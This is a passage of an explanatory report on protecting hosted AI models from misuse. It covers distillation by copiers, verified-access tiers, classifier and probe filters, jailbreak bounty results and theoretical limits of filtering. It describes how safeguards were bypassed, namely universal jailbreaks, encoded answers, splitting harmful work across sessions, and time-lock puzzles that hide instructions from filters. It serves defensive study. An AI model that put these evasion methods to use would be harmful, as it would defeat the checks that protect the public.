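A provider that gives altered answers to suspected copiers will sometimes suspect the wrong people. Suppose it has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers, and a detector that catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 900 copiers and 999 honest customers, so more than half of those receiving altered answers would have done nothing wrong. The provider could wait for stronger evidence, but copiers would collect unaltered answers in the meantime.

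A customer whose request is blocked can complain, rephrase it or use another model, but one who receives a subtly worse answer has no warning that anything is wrong and, if the answer is software, may install it. Degrading answers works only while the provider keeps it secret, so the provider cannot tell innocent users what it did without also telling the copiers.

Even when a provider correctly identifies a copier, altering the answers it receives may harm other people. Moonshot and DeepSeek showed Claude's answers to their own customers, so any alteration would have reached people who did not know they were using Claude. Resellers serve both copiers and ordinary users. Some copiers use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and altering every answer to such a key would also give bad answers to the company it was stolen from.

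Copiers are among the people most likely to notice such countermeasures. According to the advisory, they use sophisticated quality checks to detect them, whereas a small business using Claude to draft a contract has no comparable system for checking thousands of answers. A talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, the method described earlier for making answers less useful to a student model, reported that the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% at a setting where the teacher model still solved 80% of the problems. The altered reasoning was mostly sensible, but it contained oddities that quality checks might find, such as computer-networking code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that filtering could get around the defence.

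Following the agencies' advice is therefore safest when the altered answer is still correct and complete, for example when the wording is changed or more of the reasoning is withheld. Deliberate errors are much harder to justify, particularly in medicine, engineering or software. In doubtful cases an open refusal does less harm, even though a copier learns more from it.

### How much do the copies owe to distillation?

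The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development. But scale is better evidence of how much effort the companies put in than of what they gained, since companies often spend heavily on data that turns out to be of little use.

Lambert was more sceptical in February. He judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Moonshot and MiniMax collected between them could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in those companies' abilities. He noted that answers from a stronger model sometimes make a student model worse, and that finding out which ones help is itself a research problem.

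The September figures weaken the part of his argument that rests on volume. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times the number he dismissed. His other main point does not depend on volume. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. Another company's model cannot make the student model's attempts for it, so the copier still needs its own chips, software and expertise. A stronger model can still help with this stage by writing the tasks and grading the attempts. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude for both.

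Companies outside China also distill their competitors' models. Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published on Interconnects, quotes Elon Musk's testimony in his court case against OpenAI. Asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk first said that AI companies generally distill each other, then answered "Partly". Lambert adds that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models and his own team's Olmo models learned from other developers' models. He objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because he thinks the problem is the use of false identities and the extraction of hidden reasoning, which he would call API abuse. He worries that a broad crackdown would mostly hurt Western academics and small companies that depend on distillation or on Chinese open-weight models.

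Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that the American companies had classed the copying as a violation of their terms of service, which is a breach of contract. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks a claim for theft of trade secrets is very unlikely to succeed under current law, but that using false identities or evading access limits could support a civil or criminal claim. Account controls may therefore be useful even when they fail to keep a copier out, because someone who had to lie to get past them has left evidence of fraud.

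Lambert doubts that providers can fully stop distillation while they sell access through an API. A company could keep its best model for its own products, but he thinks no leading developer will risk giving up the API business. He also accepts that distillation can produce very large gains in a particular skill, especially for a company that has not built its own training for that skill. A model could therefore have gained a dangerous skill from someone else's model even if most of its general ability came from its developer's own work.

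Zhipu, for example, distilled the cyber abilities of leading US models while developing a model of its own, according to Anthropic. Blocking dangerous subjects cannot fully prevent this, since a student model can, Anthropic found, become more capable in biology or cybersecurity from exchanges that contain little about either. All seven companies in Anthropic's September report targeted generally available models. Anthropic observed no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected customers.

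## What does limiting powerful models to verified users achieve?

Copiers could open thousands of accounts because an ordinary account requires little proof of identity. Developers have started to require more proof for access to their models' most dangerous abilities. They block many cybersecurity and biology requests from ordinary customers but answer more of them from people who have shown who they are and what work they do.

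The idea goes back to *Structured access*, which Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford published in 2022. He proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with it instead of handing out copies. Developers would have to limit what people could do with the model and stop them from removing those limits. Shevlane treated AI software as a tool as well as information, so people can use it without possessing it. A developer can then offer the same model to different people on different terms.

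In 2025, OpenAI began requiring developers who wanted certain advanced models to show a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access*. It followed this with a cybersecurity programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions meant to stop attackers had long hindered defenders too, because their requests can look the same. In April, the company added further tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

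Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in a few weeks (Fortune, 2026). The company gave access only to selected organisations that secure important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

### Who qualifies, and for what

Both companies now run tiered programmes for cybersecurity. Anthropic revised its programme on 6 October 2026, and OpenAI has renamed its own Daybreak.

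| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
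| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals from the strongest general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has stricter checks at each higher tier of access. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a photo ID and describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised accreditation or a public record of reporting flaws. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a sample of its work or a client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

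OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a security key, a small device whose secret nobody can copy. Users need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the company's most specialised model, even within Daybreak Red.

Approving a company does not immediately change what its employees can do. For OpenAI's Daybreak, an administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects, and someone then has to select it for each request. Anthropic's larger customers also assign access by role or workspace. This applies the principle of least privilege fairly directly, since a security engineer can have the extra abilities while the rest of the company does not.

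Verified users also accept closer monitoring. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone enrolled except exempt organisations, and by default its staff may review conversations that automated systems flag. Some filters stay on in every tier, and Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities regardless of a user's credentials.

Biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations whose research fits their institutional mission. They must name someone responsible for managing insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI limited its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to qualified US companies in April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*), then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

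People can also benefit from a restricted model without operating it themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Because the customer cannot ask the model to write an attack, this arrangement depends less on judging the customer correctly, although a list of unrepaired flaws would still help someone who submitted stolen code.

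### What a check can establish

A photo ID and a live selfie connect an account to a real person, which gives the police someone to investigate if the account is misused. A business registration shows that a company exists, and an email address at its domain suggests that the applicant belongs to it. A payment method is much weaker evidence because it shows only that someone can charge a particular card. Certificates and published work show skill, but they don't distinguish attackers from defenders, since both need it.

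None of this shows what a person intends. An employee with a clean record may later take a bribe, and a real penetration-testing firm (one that attacks systems with their owners' permission) may take a job it should have refused. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but the model cannot directly check that approval. Applicants also self-report much of the information about their security, including whether they run background checks. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

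The checks also verify only the person who applied, and someone else may use the account later. Physical security keys reduce this problem because a thief in another country cannot sign in with a password alone. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December, it will not accept API keys in that tier at all. These measures do little to stop a colleague from using an unlocked computer, or a verified user from running requests for a friend.

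Verification can also fail at the start. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and told the account holders to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

### When someone else uses the access

The best-documented case of stolen access comes from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people, and in February 2025 it named four of them, living in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group used customwers' credentials exposed in public sources, altered what the services could do, and resold access. Buyers used this access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things.

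These were ordinary commercial accounts, not a verified tier, but stricter customer checks would not have helped because the customers were genuine. A court later let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Microsoft considers this a powerful deterrent, but the wider trade continued. In October 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported that attackers had built an AI agent to take over exposed models and use them to steal more credentials.

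Unauthorised users also gained access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had deliberately restricted. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which summarised a Bloomberg report, they were a small group from a private online forum and gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. Fortune reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. When Bloomberg published the story, the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks and reportedly still had access. They had apparently not used it for cyberattacks.

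Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, but it is unclear whether its own monitoring had noticed anything. The episode is the clearest sign so far of the limits of vetting organisations, because Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully and the group that reportedly gained access did not need to be one of them. It also suggests that more people can reach a restricted model than the list of approved users includes, since staff at every supplier that hosts or tests the model can reach it too.

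### Who is left out

Honest users give up some privacy when they are verified. OpenAI checks identities through an outside company, Persona, and Biometric Update reports that the checks use a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. In cybersecurity, retaining conversations creates a further risk because they may describe flaws that a customer has not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage that they control.

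Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tiers. At Anthropic, that still gives them access to Mythos models for defensive work. At OpenAI, individuals with Daybreak Blue still face the standard restrictions on GPT-6.2 Astra, so they have to use a weaker model than a large company would for tasks that trigger those restrictions. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) had already asked how such programmes could avoid entrenching inequality among researchers, and recommended a common procedure for granting access across different AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI still set their own tests and require separate applications.

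Access also depends on location. OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. A hospital in such a region may run the same software as an American one and face the same attackers. In September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted US organisations and, for the first time, did not give the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to a frontier model before launch. AISI is a government body that tests such models for danger, so few organisations have a better reason to use them.

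The developer decides who may use these abilities, and applicants have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain what caused it, and Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic also requires separate approval before a security firm can use the programme to serve customers, while OpenAI sends such firms to a partner programme. Because both companies sell security tools themselves, each has some control over which rivals can build on its best models. This could worry a small security firm even if both companies act fairly.

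Governments can take over the decision about who gets access. In June 2026, US export controls that covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order apparently followed a report of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards that had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. Later that month, Anthropic restored Mythos to selected organisations with the government's permission, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

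Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the controls. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes its organiser, Alex Stamos, as saying the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Better identity checks might have reduced the disruption by letting Anthropic keep serving people the order did not cover, but they would also make similar orders easier to issue. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, already advises companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality.

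### How far behind are open-weight models?

All these burdens would be hard to justify if attackers could soon download an equally capable model. People can run an open-weight model without anyone's approval, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that they can also remove its safeguards. Restrictions on hosted models would then mostly inconvenience people who follow rules. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reaches roughly this conclusion, arguing that freely available models are already extremely useful for several kinds of offensive work.

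The strength of the objection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In mid-2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2, which was released that June and was the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. It compared GLM-5.2 with closed models that had reached the same level earlier. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. Epoch has also measured the gap in general ability, and *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests, some with published questions and some without.

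| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | About 4 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined cybersecurity index | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined general index | 4 on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 |

Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models if developers have trained them on similar questions. The Decoder reports that AISI considers its result on long attacks the weaker of its two because it comes from fewer scenarios. The gap seems to be closing, since AISI had earlier estimated it at 6 to 10 months based on internal tests.

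These figures measure how long ago a closed model was as good as today's best open one, but they don't predict how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best closed one. The difference matters after a sudden advance. Epoch's analysis of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face describes Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as very large leaps in cyber ability, which open-weight models had not matched when the analysis was published. Counting back six or seven months from Epoch's October estimate gives a range from mid-March to mid-April, which includes the date Mythos Preview was announced, so the estimate doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected models with such abilities to become more common within 6 to 12 months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*.

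The lag also depends on how well providers prevent copying. Anthropic accuses Zhipu, GLM's developer, of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models. If the copying worked, Zhipu used ordinary accounts to obtain some of the abilities that American companies were restricting to verified users, and put them in a model that anyone could download.

### What defenders can do with a head start

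Anthropic's reply is that a delay is worth having. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before similar models became widely available or reached attackers. Whether a particular organisation benefits can be put roughly as

months of protection = lag − (months to find + months to repair + months to install)

Suppose attackers get a comparable tool six months after verified users do. A cloud company that takes a month to find a flaw, a month to repair it and almost no time to install the repair is protected four months before attackers get the tool. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year could take twelve months to install the same repair, which would leave it exposed for eight months. The repair is still worth making, because once the hospital has installed it, no future model can use that flaw.

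Repairs also reach people who never had access to the model. If a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, a small business in an unsupported country gets the fix with its next update. This partly answers the complaint about exclusion, but it doesn't help an organisation with software it wrote for itself, which nobody else will check.

The argument also depends on developers giving defenders access quickly. Anthropic took six months, about as long as the estimated lag, to expand from its first Glasswing partners to a programme in which verified individuals could apply for Mythos models. An independent researcher approved in October may therefore have missed most of the head start that Mythos Preview gave. Newer Mythos versions restore some of it, because approved defenders always work with a more recent model than attackers can download. Faster vetting would preserve more of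 the head start, but rushed checks would approve more people who would misuse the models.

In biology, defenders have much less to gain from a few months, because they can't develop and distribute a fix for a weakness in the human body overnight. OpenAI notes that a new drug in the United States typically takes 10 to 15 years from the discovery of a target to approval, which is at least 20 times as long as a six-month lag. An emergency can make this much faster. The first Covid-19 vaccines took under a year, but their developers knew which virus they were targeting. Defenders preparing for an unknown virus have to rely on general measures such as better detection, faster vaccine production and stocks of protective equipment.

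Such measures are still worth speeding up. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI applies the head-start argument to biology by giving vetted developers model access to build new defences. But most of these defences need factories, trials and public money, which better model access does not provide. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so the danger may grow more slowly than the models' abilities.

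Restricting biology models is therefore useful more for keeping the number of capable people small than for gaining time to remove the weakness. Restriction may also shut out fewer legitimate users, because far fewer people need help with dangerous pathogens than with securing software. But the benefit lasts only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, which a developer's identity checks can't prevent.

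## Can filters on requests and answers stop misuse?

Most users of a hosted model never apply for verified access, and the provider relies largely on filters to keep the model's most dangerous abilities from them. The 2025 survey called these filters "AI firewalls", after the firewalls that block rule-breaking traffic between computer networks. An AI firewall usually uses a smaller model to score how dangerous a text is, and intervenes when the score exceeds a threshold.

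Programmers have checked what users type for decades, but mostly in form fields. For a date of birth, they can write a rule that accepts every valid date and rejects everything else, without knowing who might attack the form or how. Nobody can write such a rule for requests to a chatbot. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible requests of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but whether one of the others is dangerous depends on what it means.

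A program can reliably enforce a rule about form, such as a ban on certain words, but a rule about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crime, requires judgement. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that a provider could regain that reliability by allowing only requests or answers from an approved list, but the model would then be much less useful. For example, a bank's chatbot that chooses among 200 prepared answers is easy to check but can't help anyone write a program.

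### How to train a filter from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented filters for free text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company builds them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals.
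2. A model that has not learned to refuse writes requests of every kind on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and imitates the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents further attacks.
4. The developers train an input filter and an output filter on the results. They add harmless examples from contractors, so that the filters also learn what to leave alone.

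The input filter reads the whole request before the model answers. The output filter works while the model is writing. After each token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer at the first token t for which

P(complete answer is harmful | first t tokens) > threshold.

Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

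When a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting thousands of real attacks. The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of forbidden content, because without it the filters block too many harmless requests.

### What the first tests found

The best-known results for Constitutional Classifiers come from human attacks on an early prototype and an automated test of an improved version that was efficient enough to use.

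In the human test, 183 of the 405 people Anthropic invited took an active part. Over two months, they spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports submitted succeeded on all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could hardly have offered it to customers.

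The improved version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, reports a test with 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts. Claude blocked 14% of them on its own and over 95% with the filters. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, which was too few to be statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for people who asked about chemistry.

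In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against chemical weapons questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The filters held for five days, then four people got answers to all eight questions. One of the four used a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the chemistry. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

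One participant's apparent success against the prototype in the earlier test came from a fault in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. A filter's correct decision is of little use if the rest of the system doesn't act on it promptly.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the testers' requests. An unguarded model gave harmful answers to about 16% of the requests, and a model trained to refuse did so for about 14%. Adding the input filter reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The second filter stopped three-quarters of what the first let through, whereas in OpenAI's cybersecurity figures, a second check appeared to add little. But these results come from the strict prototype, and a more permissive filter would probably let more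 through.

Even an imperfect filter can help a lot when an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a usable answer for each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a model like this as an illustration, since real steps are not independent and an attacker may fill some gaps from other sources. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, where one working answer may be enough to break into a system.

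### The 2026 systems

Further testing showed that the original output filter missed some harmful answers because it read them without the requests behind them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that reads both sides of the conversation. The new filter cost 50% more to run than the previous pair, so Anthropic put a cheaper filter in front of it, as OpenAI does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a quick first check ruled out most candidates.

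The final version uses a probe for the first check. A probe is a small calculation on the numbers a model produces internally as it works. It costs almost nothing because the model has already computed those numbers. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate filter examines it too, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

| System | Computing cost (previous design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test requests | Ordinary requests refused |
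|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper filter, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in the extra computing needed, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at about 1% for the final version when it guards Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The new rate is just under a third lower than the 0.073% in the table.

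The gain in security is less certain. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. At the previous design's rate they would have found about four, but even at that rate they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the final version and the two before it could easily be due to chance.

Universal jailbreaks seem to have become harder to find. Testers found four for the previous design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the single filter, after 100 hours. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme found none for the last two versions. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, found some for the version with two filters in sequence. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center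 for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June 2026 update and considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

Other developers have built probes for cybersecurity, where models increasingly work as agents over long sessions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the AI company Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The researchers divided recorded sessions into short pieces and labelled each one, so that the probe could learn to tell a harmful request from a harmless reply to it. When set to flag at most 5% of deliberately difficult harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text. The probe reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6%, but it needed an extra processor.

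When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. A replay can't show how attackers would adapt to the probe. Attacks also counted as blocked even if the probe flagged them only at the end of the answer, when a user might already have read most of it.

Developers can make a filter much less restrictive by rewriting its rules. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that blocked nearly all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the filter, which cut the biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results, which are easier to allow because these questions look quite different from dangerous ones. But the filter still diverts questions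 about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so biologists can't yet use the model for professional research.

### Ten harmful requests in ten million

Because harmful requests are rare, nearly all of a filter's alarms can be false even when its error rate is low. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others. On an average day, the filter would block about 10,000 harmless requests and 9.5 harmful ones.

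| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate requests | About 10,000 | About 9,990,000 |

Only about one flagged request in 1,050 is harmful. Computer security specialists call the tendency to overlook this the base-rate fallacy. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which examines ways to detect jailbreaks from a model's internal activity, cites work by Axelsson on the same problem in network intrusion detection.

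This filter may be acceptable as an automatic block, since it lets through 999 of every 1,000 legitimate requests and most people it blocks can rephrase their requests or use another model. But having people review every flag would be very inefficient. At five minutes per flag, the reviews would take about 830 hours a day, the full working time of 104 people. Each reviewer would see a harmful request about once every 11 working days and might well have stopped looking carefully by then. Banning accounts after a single flag would be worse, since it would ban about a thousand honest customers for every attacker.

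A second filter can make human review practical. If it kept 95% of the harmful requests and only 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would spend roughly nine hours reading about 100 legitimate requests and nine harmful ones. This works only if the second filter doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, and both may wrongly flag a medical question about nerve agents. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate filter agreed less often than two separate filters did, which helps explain why the combination worked well. At the rates they observed, about 550,000 of 10 million exchanges would go to the second check, and 5,000 would be refused.

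Reviewers can also look at accounts instead of single requests. But false alarms cluster among security engineers and biologists, so a list of the most frequently flagged accounts would mix attackers with the professionals who most need the model. If false alarms were random, a customer who sent 100 requests a day would trigger about three a month, so 20 flags in one afternoon would stand out.

Account records also matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that investigates the account after the fifth attempt, instead of only blocking requests, may prevent the other 15.

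### When the attacker also reports flaws

Along with a guide to Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic published four categories of use that the filters try to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing working attacks | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Block a large share |
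| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

High-risk dual use includes much of the daily work of security professionals. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work here differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", but anyone can claim to have permission in the text of a request.

A case from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse shows how little a person's work may reveal about their intent. The company disrupted several people it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them had used Claude to break into a software supplier. This attacker also claimed to have received bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the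 finder means to report it, exploit it or do both. A history of paid reports would normally count as evidence of honesty, and Anthropic accepts a public record of reporting flaws from firms that apply for its Red Team Access.

Anthropic's charges also suggest that cybersecurity is difficult to filter. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests blocked by the filters with the lowest false positive rates, which covered biology, distillation and the development of leading AI models, but not cybersecurity.

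A filter's failure matters less if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. In the report that led to the June 2026 export controls, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws it had found. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. On the severity scale Anthropic has since proposed, a jailbreak that gives attackers no new ability is rated only informational, however easily it works. This is sensible, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in treating this bypass as minor, so such ratings would be more credible from someone other than the model's developer.

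### What theory rules out

Some problems would remain even if developers had unlimited training data. Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a particular way. A filter that recognised all malicious code would need such a procedure. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but antivirus software faces a similar difficulty in practice.

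A related argument is that a model could answer in a code that only the reader can undo. A filter that sees only the answer couldn't tell whether it was harmless or a disguised version of something harmful, so it would have to allow everything or block everything. This assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the filter doesn't know which codes the reader can undo. Real models become less accurate when they use such disguises. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks that disguised requests and answers, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

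Glukhov and colleagues' most practical argument is that people can assemble something harmful from harmless parts. Backup software encrypts files, and so does ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Someone who asks for each component separately may get only harmless answers, none of which even a perfect filter would have reason to block. The argument holds only if the user knows or can learn how the parts fit together, and nobody connects the requests. A person with that knowledge gains less from the model than a beginner would, but may still save months of work.

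Anthropic's report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The filters blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group divided its work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic discovered the group through an internal investigation into weapons development that could cover many sessions together.

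Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, take a different approach, based on cryptography. They ask whether a developer can always build a filter that is much faster than the model it protects, and prove that the answer is no if time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a certain amount of computing. One design requires the solver to calculate

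x^(2^t) mod N

where N is the product of two large secret prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square the number t times, one after another, and extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. A model with enough computing time could open the puzzle and follow the instructions inside, while a much faster filter could not even tell that they were there.

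The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that today's commercial models have this weakness, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct is contrived. The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. A separate theorem about filtering answers applies even to filters that run for longer than the model, but it concerns a malicious model and harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. It has little bearing on instructions for making a bomb, which an expert would recognise immediately.

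These results show that outside filters cannot offer a general guarantee against misuse, but providers still have several options. They can use a filter as powerful as the model, though this may cost nearly as much as running the model twice. They can also use probes, which read the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues' proof about requests does not cover probes, but nobody has proved that probes are secure. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security and reducing the risk with access controls and user monitoring.

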